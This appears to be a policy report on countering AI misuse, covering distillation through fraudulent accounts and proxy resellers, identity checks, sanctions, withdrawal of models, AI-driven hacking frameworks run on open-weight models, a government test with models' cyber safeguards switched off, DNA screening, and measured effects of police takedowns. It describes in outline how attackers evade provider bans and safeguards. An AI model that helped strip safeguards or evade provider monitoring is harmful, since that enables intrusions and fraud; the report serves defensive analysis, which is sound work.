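The largest known example of mass revocation involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese firms had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 per account. A frequent, honest user could easily have that many in a few months, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or near-identical questions.

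Faster detection makes this kind of copying more expensive. If Anthropic had banned each account after 67 exchanges, the firms would have needed about 240,000 accounts to collect the same 16 million exchanges. If an account costs $20 to set up, the bill would rise from about $480,000 to $4.8 million. That would deter a petty fraudster, but a company that wants a leading AI model might consider it a bargain. Banning an account also doesn't remove the answers that the firms have already saved.

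In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the companies' complaint in a memo to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of hiding behind proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities. According to ASIS International, the memo also warned that these actors could remove the safety protections from copied models. If someone then published a copy's files, anyone could run it without refusals, and no provider could revoke their access.

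On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling the practice the core of the firms' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

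The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests. A single provider could not easily produce such a list, because it sees only the use of its own models. Agencies that can collect intelligence in China are also better placed than any company to judge what the Chinese government knew.

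But an advisory has no legal force. It does not freeze money, and the companies still have to ban the accounts themselves. The advisory also came almost two years after the campaigns allegedly began, although the agencies may have warned providers privately before then. WaterISAC passed the warning on to water utilities in *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), but utilities can do very little about distillation.

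TheNote's short summary of the advisory describes a grey market of proxy resellers, known as "transfer stations", that help buyers get around geographic restrictions. If the summary is accurate, laboratories that copy models and criminals who attack companies may be buying access in similar ways, and a provider that learns to recognize resellers' accounts would hinder both.

China rejected the accusations the next day. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes the Commerce Ministry calling distillation "a common practice" worldwide, including in America. The ministry accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if it suppressed Chinese companies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation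 advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies call it a legitimate technique. They object to how the firms got the answers, through misused accounts and disguised requests. Whether these six used false accounts doesn't depend on how many companies distil models. The logs could help settle the question, but publishing them would show future customers how to avoid detection.

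### Checking who the customer is

A provider could try to prevent fraudulent accounts by checking each customer's identity before opening an account. Some such checks already exist, and governments have considered requiring more.

| Check | Status | What the customer provides | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure account | In force when Microsoft sued | Accurate name, location and contact details | Anyone who fails Microsoft's separate eligibility criteria for OpenAI's models |
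| OpenAI's verification of organizations | Introduced in April 2025 for some models | A government-issued identity document | People without an accepted document |
| US Commerce Department rule for cloud companies | Proposed in January 2024 | Foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses | Foreign customers who can't or won't prove who they are |

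The Commerce Department's proposal covers companies that rent out computing power. It would help identify the customer who rented ten machines to look for stolen passwords. It would not clearly apply to a company that sells only a chatbot, so the provider's own rules matter more in that case.

Criminals have beaten checks like these. In another Microsoft case, a group called Fox Tempest sold certificates that make malicious software look trustworthy to a computer. According to Internet Cases, the court's May 2026 ruling mentions forged government documents and shell companies that got past identity checks. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize the group's domain partly because the group had kept selling after Microsoft revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025.

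Still, a check that criminals can beat may raise their costs. Microsoft's case list also includes Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and earned millions of dollars. Microsoft says that seizing the group's infrastructure, together with better detection, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%. If the group earned $7.5 million, it made one cent per account, far less than the price of a forged passport. When OpenAI introduced its check, it also let each document verify only one organization every 90 days, so anyone who wanted 24,000 verified accounts within three months would have needed about 24,000 documents.

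Identity checks would not have stopped the thefts from Azure's customers, because the stolen keys belonged to real companies that had already identified themselves. If checks make fraudulent accounts expensive, stolen keys will become more valuable, and criminals will probably steal more of them. Providers that tighten identity checks therefore also need to tighten key security.

The loss of privacy depends mostly on how many people have to show an identity document. If OpenAI checked all of its 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly all the documents would come from people who have done nothing wrong. Anyone who stole those records could impersonate their owners for years. The checks would also deter people with good reasons for anonymity, such as a dissident asking about asylum or a teenager asking about abuse at home.

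A provider could check only customers who want riskier abilities, as Anthropic does when security professionals apply to have some blocks lifted. Checking only heavy users is less promising, because the distillation accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and whoever runs 24,000 accounts can split the work further to stay below any threshold.

### Sanctions on named groups

Sanctions go further than a provider's ban because they bind every company in the country that imposes them. A criminal whom Anthropic has banned can still open an account with Google, but if the US Treasury puts them on its sanctions list, American companies generally may not do business with them. Neither measure affects honest users of those services.

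The state has to identify people before it can sanction them, though. Microsoft took seven months to name four people after discovering the stolen keys. Even then, sanctions work only if providers recognize the person, who is unlikely to open an account under their own name. American sanctions on Iran already prohibited most sales of services there, yet one of the Storm-2139 defendants apparently lives in Iran. He didn't need his own account because he allegedly had keys belonging to companies that were customers.

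Large companies are easier to sanction than criminals because they have bank accounts, foreign customers and reputations to protect. Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and the United States accused the company of distilling American models and threatened investigations and sanctions. China denied the accusation in a reply that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Just Security argues that the United States should use its existing legal powers against distillation in escalating phases.

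In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. A company that can't buy access to American models openly can still buy it from a reseller, and the listing does not seem to have kept Z.AI away from those models, since the three agencies still named the company in September 2026.

Broader sanctions would hurt their targets more, but they would also affect people who had nothing to do with the copying. Alibaba, for example, runs shops and a cloud business used by millions of companies. China has threatened to retaliate, and a trade dispute could easily cost more than the copied answers are worth. Sanctions on a gang of extortionists are much less likely to provoke retaliation, but they are also less likely to affect the gang.

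### Withdrawing a model from everyone

Export controls limit what companies may supply to foreigners, and governments often use them against a particular buyer, as with Z.AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead applied them to Anthropic's two most advanced models, which Anthropic had to withdraw and then restored on 1 July. Software engineers lost access along with any spies using the models, so this was a model-level restriction, although a government imposed it and the models had not changed. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, argues that the US government now has a licensing system in practice.

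An order like this, whatever the reason for it, doesn't require anyone to find the dangerous users, prove who they are or recognize them when they come back under another name. It also stops people every monitor has missed, at least until they switch to another company's model or to one they can run themselves.

In the earlier example, extortionists hold ten of a provider's 10,000 accounts. If stopping an extortionist saves $500,000 and cutting off an honest user costs $1,000, withdrawing the model would save $5 million and cost nearly $10 million. Banning only the accounts that the classifier flags would stop eight of the ten, saving $4 million at a cost of about $100,000. Withdrawal would also stop the two extortionists whom the classifier missed, but it would cost about $9.9 million more, so it is worthwhile only if each of them would have done more than about $5 million of damage. A crew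 that steals payment records from a large company might do that much, and so might someone trying to make a biological weapon, but most fraudsters would not.

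## Attacks with open-weight models: autumn 2026

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 worked because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Such models contributed to the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September that the NCSC reported on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software, which attackers combine with cheap open models or resold access.

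The NCSC calls this software "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs the tools, reads the results and picks the next step, often against many targets at once. Developers designed these frameworks so that organizations could test their own defences. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

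### Artex and the models behind it

Artex has drawn the most attention of any framework. Its developer released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August, according to the FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). In some cases they controlled privileged accounts less than three hours after first targeting an organization. One group stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

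Artex has no model of its own, so the operator connects it to one, which can be Claude or GPT but is more often Chinese. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the attackers' installations that researchers analysed. The FBI attributes this to the models' ability, low price and apparent lack of safeguards against such use. Refusals by American models may therefore have pushed some attackers towards DeepSeek, but the price alone could also explain the choice.

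States use Artex too. Microsoft said in October that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used it in an attack that went through ConnectWise, a company whose backup service many other firms rely on. The security company CrowdStrike linked it to a Chinese group that targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries on several continents.

### What agencies counted and what they inferred

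The phrase "marked rise" does not indicate how large the increase was. The American cyber agency CISA said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, but it gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The FBI warned on 5 December of campaigns since at least October against governments, police and critical infrastructure, but it also gave no count.

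When the NCSC launched its annual review on 3 November, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true if attackers who used to work by hand have switched to frameworks, because AI-assisted attacks would then rise while the total stayed about the same. Monthly counts of attacks with and without AI would show whether that happened. The NCSC does keep some counts, such as the 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure that it handled between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly.

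The best public count comes from Japan, whose privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). This may overstate the number of break-ins, because one break-in at a shared supplier can produce a report from every customer. AI is thought to have played a part in many of the breaches, but this has not been established.

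The European Commission confirmed that AI was involved in an attack it first detected on 22 October. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, which may have caused some of the disruption. Its spokesperson did not name the AI tool, but an EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, had identified it as Artex. Most services have since come back, but *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the full damage was still unclear.

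In one version of its November alert, the FBI wrote that the ConnectWise attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. In the version that Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced a few days later, it wrote only that the attackers had attempted to sign in to them. Microsoft, which investigated the attack, also describes attempts, so the second version is probably right.

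Public alarm can lead people to believe in attacks that never happened. The November alert came out during a run of large outages at Microsoft, banks and American airports, but officials linked none of them to Artex (Stanton 2026, in *What is ARTEX?*).

Investigators infer AI's involvement from evidence of varying strength. The FBI's December warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists as signs of AI very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the immediate use of newly found passwords. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI.) Speed alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts are fast too. The word "artex" in the attacker's traffic is much stronger evidence, but an attacker can change it. Evidence from the attacker's own server is stronger still, and the FBI describes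 scripts it found on such servers.

AI's role in fraud is even harder to measure. The FBI received reports of $8.6 billion in losses from investment scams in 2025, of which $632 million, or about 7%, was confirmed as involving AI. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the bureau thinks the true share could be higher. Victims usually can't tell whether a model wrote the messages they received.

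### When nobody else runs the model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model downloads its files once. After that, the framework sends its requests to the model within the same computer or across the attacker's own network, so no provider can log them or ban the user, and there is no traffic to a provider to analyse. The site that supplied the files may have a record of the download, but it has the same record for every student and company that downloaded the model.

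An open-weight model doesn't have to run on the attacker's own computer, however. Good models need expensive graphics processors, and it is often cheaper to pay somebody else to run them. The evidence that remains depends on who that is:

| Where the open-weight model runs | Who receives the requests | What a Western agency could do |
|---|---|---|
| A Western company that hosts open models | That company | Demand its records; the company could also ban the user |
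| The Chinese developer's own service | The developer | Very little without China's cooperation |
| Machines the attacker rents from a cloud company | Only the attacker | Demand the customer's name and payment details |
| The attacker's own hardware | Only the attacker | Nothing, until the attacker makes a mistake or police seize the computer |

The FBI's alert describes Artex as connecting to outside model providers, so many of this autumn's attackers probably still sent their requests to a company. If Western hosts monitored their customers more closely, some attackers would move to a Chinese service or to their own machines. They would pay more or get worse service in some cases, but agencies could no longer see their requests.

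### What agencies can still see

Attackers who run a model on their own hardware still have to send something to the victim. Martin reports that the NCSC considers the frameworks easy to detect because they search exhaustively and make a lot of noise, although it warns that future ones may be stealthier. The FBI also considers the attacks noisy but adds that they leave defenders little time to respond.

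Suppose a company's security staff work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, and a three-hour attack begins at a random time. The attack overlaps with working hours only if it begins between 6 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a weekday. Those times make up 55 of the 168 hours in a week, so about two in three such attacks would start and finish while nobody was at work. The logs would contain the noise when staff returned, but by then the attacker would have what they came for.

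Reports from victims let an agency connect attacks that each victim sees as isolated. The FBI combined such reports with its own investigations to publish 102 internet addresses that attackers had used. It cautioned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so an attacker's old address may now belong to an unrelated customer, and it advised organizations to check addresses before blocking them.

Researchers can also search the internet for the attackers' equipment. Operators control each Artex installation from a web page called a console, and careless operators leave theirs open to anyone. Researchers had found more than 1,600 open consoles by early November, and a larger count, covering 1 June to 24 November, reached 8,427. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and careful attackers hide theirs. Still, police could ask hosting companies who rented the listed machines, whichever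 model the operators used.

Criminal markets are another source. Somebody sells a commercial version of Artex, so there are customers and payments to trace. An undercover officer can pose as a customer of that seller or of people who resell stolen accounts. None of the agencies has described doing this against Artex's users, though they would have good reason not to disclose it.

### Results and advice

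In the most visible attempt to stop Artex, its developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the removal. Nobody can tell how many would have appeared without the removal.

Victims' own defences did better. According to the FBI, security software in at least one intrusion blocked the attackers' attempts to spread to the servers that control a whole network. The attackers also listed computers that lacked such software, which suggests that they found it an obstacle. In the campaign that CrowdStrike investigated, the attackers planted malware at nine of the more than 200 organizations they targeted, although it is unclear how many of the others stopped the attack and how many the attackers abandoned.

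The British government has also tested AI on its own networks. A pilot called Project DROMOS found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical, but nobody has published how many attacks the repairs prevented.

No arrests are on record so far. The FBI announced no arrests or charges on 5 December and did not identify those responsible (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). This doesn't show that the police have failed, because these campaigns are only months old and investigations often take years. But the groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike identified are Chinese, and the police are unlikely to arrest their members even with more time.

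Much of the rest is advice. The FBI recommends that organizations let software automatically cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected machines, with staff reviewing the decisions afterwards. This would deal with attacks that happen while staff are at home, but it would also lock out some honest employees. If a ministry wrongly locked out 20 people a day for half an hour each, it would lose ten hours of work a day, which is much less disruptive than ten days without a payroll system.

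The NCSC advises organizations to disconnect whatever they can from the internet and to patch the rest within hours. According to The Record, it had already told them to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers many old flaws at once. Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy. Both are plans with no results yet.

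### A biological plot planned offline

An epidemic cannot be undone, whereas a company can usually rebuild its computers after a cyberattack. If someone plans a biological attack with an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider sees the requests and no victim has logs to examine, so an agency's first chance to notice may come when the person tries to get laboratory materials.

One such material is synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a database of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the sequence, and the company can refuse the order and alert the authorities. The screening is the same whether the customer planned the work with Claude, an offline model or a textbook.

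When screening flags an unknown buyer, the alarm is also much more likely to indicate a real threat than one raised by monitoring conversations. Many innocent people ask chatbots about dangerous viruses, but very few people outside recognised laboratories have any reason to order the viruses' DNA. Reviewers can often resolve the alarm by phoning the buyer's institute.

The law on screening DNA orders was weak going into 2026. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, screen voluntarily, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. In the United States, White House rules from 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy from companies that screen, but did not require screening by companies whose customers had no federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the rules revised or replaced within 90 days, but the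 White House missed that deadline. British guidance from October 2024 was voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but EU laws usually take more than a year to pass and longer to apply.

The most obvious gap in DNA screening is that some companies don't screen orders, and a buyer needs only one of them. Some laboratories also make DNA on their own machines, so no outside company sees an order. Screening software can miss altered sequences too. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins had got past several screening programs. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

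Even a perfect screen would miss other plots. Some need no synthetic DNA, and a scientist at a real institute with a plausible project would pass the customer check. The applicants whose virus study Anthropic's filter blocked in May 2026 planned to work at a military institute, so they might well have passed that check. If they had used an offline model, no filter would have interrupted them.

Relying on security services alone is harder to justify for biological attacks than for computer intrusion, because there are fewer checkpoints, the law doesn't reliably require the best of them, and a single miss could kill many people.

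### Old weaknesses at a new speed

For intrusions, the NCSC's November assessment supports the view that ordinary security is enough. None of the weaknesses that the frameworks exploited was new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Established good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Its annual review adds that even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had patches. The agency also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they control their networks and can monitor and change them.

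But many organizations have ignored the advice for years, so preventable attacks still succeed. Suppose a criminal crew working by hand can attack 20 organizations a month and breaks into 5% of them, or one. With a framework, it attacks 200 a month and breaks into ten, using the same weaknesses. If every organization then improves enough to halve the success rate, the crew still breaks into five a month. The success rate would have to fall to 0.5% to bring that back to one.

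The NCSC's tone changed on 1 December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It was responding to a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with many recommended defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra as $168.

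The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results approximate what the best models could do for an attacker without refusals. At that median price, attacking 100 similar networks would cost about $17,000, which an organized group could easily afford.

The simulated network was smaller than most real ones and had nobody defending it, though, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The NCSC cautions against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But it thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards, and it expects that defenders could detect such attacks.

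OpenAI can monitor and ban people who misuse GPT-6.2 Astra, but that protection is temporary. The institute's work suggests that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability in cyberattacks during 2027. Attackers could then run such a model where no provider can monitor them.

The NCSC's two assessments are compatible, because the November one describes attacks that have happened and the December one describes what models can now do. The old advice was right for the attacks of autumn 2026, and the organizations that suffered most were probably those that hadn't followed it. But faster, cheaper attacks have changed what following it requires. Installing patches every two weeks was reasonable when attackers took weeks to reach a company, but it now leaves the company exposed for most of those two weeks to software that constantly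 searches for targets.

The old advice will also stop fewer attacks if open-weight models become able to break into well-maintained networks on their own, as the two OpenAI models did. Patches fix only known flaws. Defenders can use the same models to find other flaws first, as the British government did with Project DROMOS, but they then have to repair hundreds of them, while an attacker needs only a few that they missed.

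## What police takedowns achieved against cybercrime

A takedown seizes or disables the servers, domains or accounts that a criminal service depends on. Microsoft's seizure of Storm-2139's website is one of the few takedowns in an AI case, and Microsoft hasn't published figures on how much misuse this stopped. But police have taken down other criminal services for well over a decade, and researchers have measured some of the results carefully.

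### Attacks for hire

The best measurements of the effects of takedowns concern booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it drops off the internet. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and customers include teenagers who disrupt online exams and gamers who knock opponents offline. Few customers could launch an attack without help.

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. American and British police also arrested seven people suspected of running booters. On 5 May 2023 American authorities seized 13 more addresses, mostly from booters that had come back. Britain's NCA set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them that buying attacks is a crime.

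*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) compares four separate counts of attacks. Two came from decoy computers, which pose as the badly configured machines used in a common type of booter attack and record the requests they receive. In this type, known as a UDP attack, the attacker sends small requests to such machines and forges the victim's return address, so that the machines send much larger replies to the victim. The third count came from Netscout, a company that helps networks resist attacks. The fourth came from the running totals that many booters display to impress customers, which the researchers copied every Monday for two years.

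The number of attacks also changes with the season, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Vu and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each week's attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimated how far the actual count fell below the prediction after the seizures.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before the first wave | Weekly attacks after it | Drop according to the model |
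|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys (Hopscotch) | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| Decoys (AmpPot) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

All four counts fell after the first wave, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. The data from the Hopscotch decoys are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 3% to 62%. Attacks also often fall around Christmas. The same model estimates a 37% drop in the Hopscotch data at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, although two of the other counts show no significant drop that year. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate of a 20–40% cut from the first wave as an upper bound. The drop lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect on any of the four counts.

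One such operation a year, cutting attacks by 20–40% for six weeks, would prevent only 2–5% of the year's attacks. Police would have to repeat the operation every six weeks to keep attacks down all year, and the second wave suggests that repeats can be less effective.

Replacing a seized web address is easy. Of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, 25 came back, typically within a day and often under a nearly identical name. All 11 booters seized in the second wave returned. Their customers were much slower to come back, and the replacement sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals. Some operators gave up, and at least one offered the source code for sale.

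Attacks recovered despite the takedowns, probably because customers found new booters or other ways to attack. Two booters that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks also survived both waves.

### What a phone call achieved

In 2019, Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, had applied the same kind of model to earlier police actions. They found five events that preceded significant drops in attacks worldwide:

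| Event | Drop in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

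The longest drop in attacks came after an FBI agent phoned the owner of Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, who then closed the section where booters advertised. Customers could no longer easily find or compare booters. The call may not fully explain the drop, because police had arrested the operators of the booter vDOS in Israel seven weeks earlier.

Webstresser's seizure also provoked revenge. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled for four weeks.

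The December 2018 operation seized fewer than a third as many addresses as the first wave in 2022, but its effect lasted longer. It may have hit a more concentrated market, since it closed two of the three largest booters, whereas the two largest survived in 2022. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 operation. One booter quickly resumed business under a new address.

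### Emotet and LockBit

Takedowns have kept some larger criminal groups down for much longer. Emotet was a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs, which encrypt victims' files and demand money to unlock them. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers that controlled the network and used them to remove Emotet from the infected machines. Emotet returned in November, when another criminal network began installing it on computers that network had already infected.

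The ten-month gap is probably much longer than the booters' six weeks because Emotet's operators had to infect their victims' computers again, while a booter's owner can buy a new address in minutes.

LockBit leased ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept about 80% of each ransom. It also ran a website where it published the data of victims who refused to pay. In February 2024 the National Crime Agency (NCA) announced that it had infiltrated LockBit's network and taken over its services, and police arrested two people in Poland and Ukraine. According to the NCA, it then used LockBit's website to publish articles exposing the group, and closed the site at the end of the week.

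In May the NCA and its partners identified LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could name him. Britain, the United States and Australia sanctioned him.

The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports details that would discourage victims from paying LockBit and criminals from joining it. The group did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim paid, and some of the decryption tools it supplied did not work. Up to 114 of its 194 affiliates had paid thousands to join without ever receiving a ransom. Police also obtained more than 2,500 decryption keys, which they could use to help victims who had already been attacked.

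LockBit opened a new site within days, according to TechRepublic's *Ransomware Payments Decreased by 35% in 2024*. By May it had claimed enough victims to rank again as the most active gang, though SecurityWeek's *LockBit Ransomware Again Most Active* reports that experts suspected it of inflating its numbers. The NCA found that it was listing old victims and taking credit for other gangs' attacks.

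Payments are harder to fake. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, according to CFO Dive. The NCA reported that monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73%, but it was judging its own operation less than three months after the seizure.

In May 2025 a hacker published a LockBit database covering about four months from December 2024. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, used it to estimate that the share of victims who paid had fallen from 54% to 11.5%. The two figures appear to count different things. The NCA's numbers imply that 80 of the 148 affiliates who built attacks received a ransom, which is 54%. The 11.5% matches 18 payments from 156 attacks built against companies. If both figures count affiliates, the share who received a ransom fell from 54% to 19% (10 of 54),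 a threefold drop rather than the nearly fivefold one the paper reports.

The leaked database also covers an entry-level programme that cost $777 to join. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found that LockBit had labelled 62 of the 75 users "newbie". If its best affiliates worked elsewhere in the organization, the database understates LockBit's strength. At least seven users seem to have stayed on from before the takedown, judging by their usernames.

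### Fewer payments, more attacks

LockBit's losses did not reduce ransomware as a whole. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, separates the effect on the targeted group from the effect on the whole criminal market. The LockBit case shows why this distinction matters. Attacks rose from 4,591 in 2023 to 5,289 in 2024, according to *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025) by CTIIC, the American government's centre for cyber threat intelligence. Use of RansomHub, a rival service, grew by 66% in the second half of 2024. A researcher at the security company Secureworks told Computer Weekly that LockBit's affiliates had moved to new schemes or begun working independently.

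CTIIC credits police with slowing the growth in attacks from 77% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. That may be true, but growth that fast would probably have slowed anyway, and the count relies partly on gangs' own claims.

In 2025 police continued Operation Endgame, which targets the malware that gives ransomware gangs their first access to a victim. In May several countries arrested the leaders of important malware families and seized their infrastructure. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports Chainalysis's findings that claimed attacks rose by 50% that year, while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, the lowest on record.

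Total ransomware payments barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Chainalysis had found about $820 million for 2025, compared with $813 million when it first counted 2024. It later raised the 2024 figure to $892 million as it discovered more payments, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach $900 million. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, so they earned about a third less per claimed attack. Chainalysis credits police for part of this drop, along with companies that recover better from attacks and regulators who discourage payment. Its figures cover all ransomware, so they can't show how much Endgame contributed.

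### Seizing a seller of AI access

Someone who resells access to AI models through stolen or fraudulent accounts runs a business much like a booter, with a website or chat channel and customers who could not easily get the service by themselves. If police seized the website, the seller would probably be back within a day or two but without most of the customers.

A reseller also needs a constant supply of working accounts, which the AI provider can cancel. Booter operators did not depend on a law-abiding company in this way to carry out their attacks. Police and providers acting on the same day could therefore hurt a reseller more than police alone hurt the booters.

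The booter studies suggest targeting wholesalers. Some booters sold attack capacity to smaller ones, which placed their orders automatically. Ten suppliers handled 97% of the automated orders that Vu and colleagues saw arriving at seized sites. When police seized Webstresser, several smaller booters also disappeared, probably because they had been passing their customers' orders to it. If AI resellers buy from a few large suppliers of accounts, police could shut down many resellers by finding those suppliers.

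Payments are another weak point. Collier and colleagues cite research on vDOS, which switched to Bitcoin after losing access to PayPal. Only 11% of its PayPal customers switched too, although vDOS probably remained profitable.

Takedowns like these are of little use against an espionage group that opens its own accounts, because police have no shop to close and the group's employer funds its work.

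### Police as the seller

LockBit lost affiliates partly because they could no longer trust it to protect their identities. Buyers of resold AI access have to trust the reseller with even more, because every request passes through the reseller's server. Storm-2139's relay kept records of its customers' requests. If police seized such records and publicised the seizure widely, other resellers' customers would learn that police might read their requests next.

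Police can also pose as the reseller. The NCA's fake booters drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and users of Hack Forums began warning each other about traps. Dutch police went further in 2017 by secretly running Hansa, an illegal online market, while customers were moving there from a rival that police had just closed.

A fake AI reseller would collect much better evidence than a fake booter, since people would type out what they wanted to do. But police would have to either pass requests to a working model, which would help criminals, or refuse them, which would soon drive buyers away. The NCA avoided this problem by showing a warning as soon as someone registered, which scares people off but reveals little about their plans. Vu and colleagues note that police-run services raise questions about entrapment.

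### Arrests and warnings

Arrests have reduced attacks less than one might expect. Collier and colleagues conclude that publicity about prosecutions has no consistent effect on the number of attacks. An arrest can still stop an operator from reopening the next day, but many operators live where Western police can't reach them. Khoroshev has been publicly identified since 2024, with a reward of up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The NCA defines a disruption as leaving a group "unable to operate at usual levels of activity", and The Record reports that police generally don't expect such operations to end in arrests.

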